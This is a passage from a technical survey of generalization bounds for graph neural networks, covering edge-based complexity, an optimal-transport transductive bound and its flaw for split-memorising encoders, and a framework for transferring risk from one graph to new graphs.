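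The number of edges is not always a good measure of complexity. In a complete graph with self-loops and the normalised matrix, every node receives the same average, so a graph convolutional network gives all nodes the same score and can fit almost no patterns of random signs. Esser and colleagues likewise find that their bound is no larger for a complete graph than for one without edges. A penalty on edges may still help in practice, for example by removing links between nodes of different classes.

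### Distances between learned features

*Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport* removes the weight norms. It divides the network into an encoder, which computes a feature vector for each node, and a classifier. Its bound uses the Wasserstein distance between two sets of points, the smallest average distance over which we must move one set to turn it into the other. The main term is

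(1/γ) · Σ_c M_c · average over splits of [(share of training nodes in class c) × (distance between the training and test features of class c)].

M_c is the largest ratio of margin change to feature distance over pairs of nodes. Two smaller terms account for unequal class shares and the probability of failure. The failure-probability term is only 0.13 in the Cora example.

The theorem uses the random split in place of independence and is stated to hold for all encoders at once. This cannot be true for a sufficiently flexible encoder. Suppose the encoder memorises the split and places every training node on the correct side of the decision boundary and every test node on the wrong side, so the training error is 0 and the test error is 1. The bound averages over fresh random splits, in which both parts contain similar mixtures of correctly and incorrectly placed nodes, so it is close to 0 when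 there are many labelled and unlabelled nodes. The guarantee therefore requires the encoder to be fixed before the split, but training chooses it afterwards.

Computing the distances for each class also requires the test labels. The paper includes a variant without this requirement, which compares all training features with all test features.

The bound also followed the rise and fall of the gaps with depth, whereas an earlier stability bound predicts steady growth. The paper explains this by two opposing effects. Repeated mixing brings nodes of the same class closer together, which helps, but it does the same to different classes, so the classifier has to change more sharply between them. For linear networks on a connected graph, the part of the features that can differ between nodes of equal degree shrinks like r^L, where r is the second-largest absolute eigenvalue of P. With r = 0.9, about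 12% of it remains after 20 layers. Using the bound as a penalty in training also improved accuracy, most of all on graphs where neighbours often belong to different classes.

### From one graph to new graphs

The transductive bounds do not cover how well a graph neural network trained on one social network will perform on another. Keriven and Viegas address this in a theoretical paper from November 2026, for training on a single large graph with all nodes labelled.

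They assume a random process that can generate graphs of any size n. For a fixed network, let R_n be its expected loss on graphs of size n. They call the network risk-transferable if R_n approaches a limit R as n grows, and this limit serves as the loss on new data. The condition can fail in a random graph where every pair of nodes is connected with the same probability, because a network that sums its messages can produce scores that grow with n, so its logistic loss may have no finite limit.

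For the network that minimises the training loss within a class, the excess over the best achievable limit is at most the sum of three parts:

- twice the largest difference between R_n and R over the class, called the transferability error
- twice the largest difference between the training loss and R_n, called the estimation error
- the difference between the best limit within the class and the best limit overall, called the approximation error

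Weight norms do not appear in this decomposition, but a bound on its first two parts for a particular class of networks can include them.

Keriven and Viegas then apply the framework to graphs in which every node has a hidden position. The positions determine the probabilities of edges, features and labels. They are drawn independently, but the network does not receive them as input.

This makes the problem at least as hard as ordinary learning. The paper proves that no network can have a lower expected loss on such graphs than the best predictor given the positions, and the difference can be large. Suppose each node's hidden position is one of two equally likely groups and its label is that group. A predictor given the positions makes no errors. But if edges are equally likely within and between the groups and the features are uninformative, a network given only the graph and the features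 can do no better than chance, however large the graph is.
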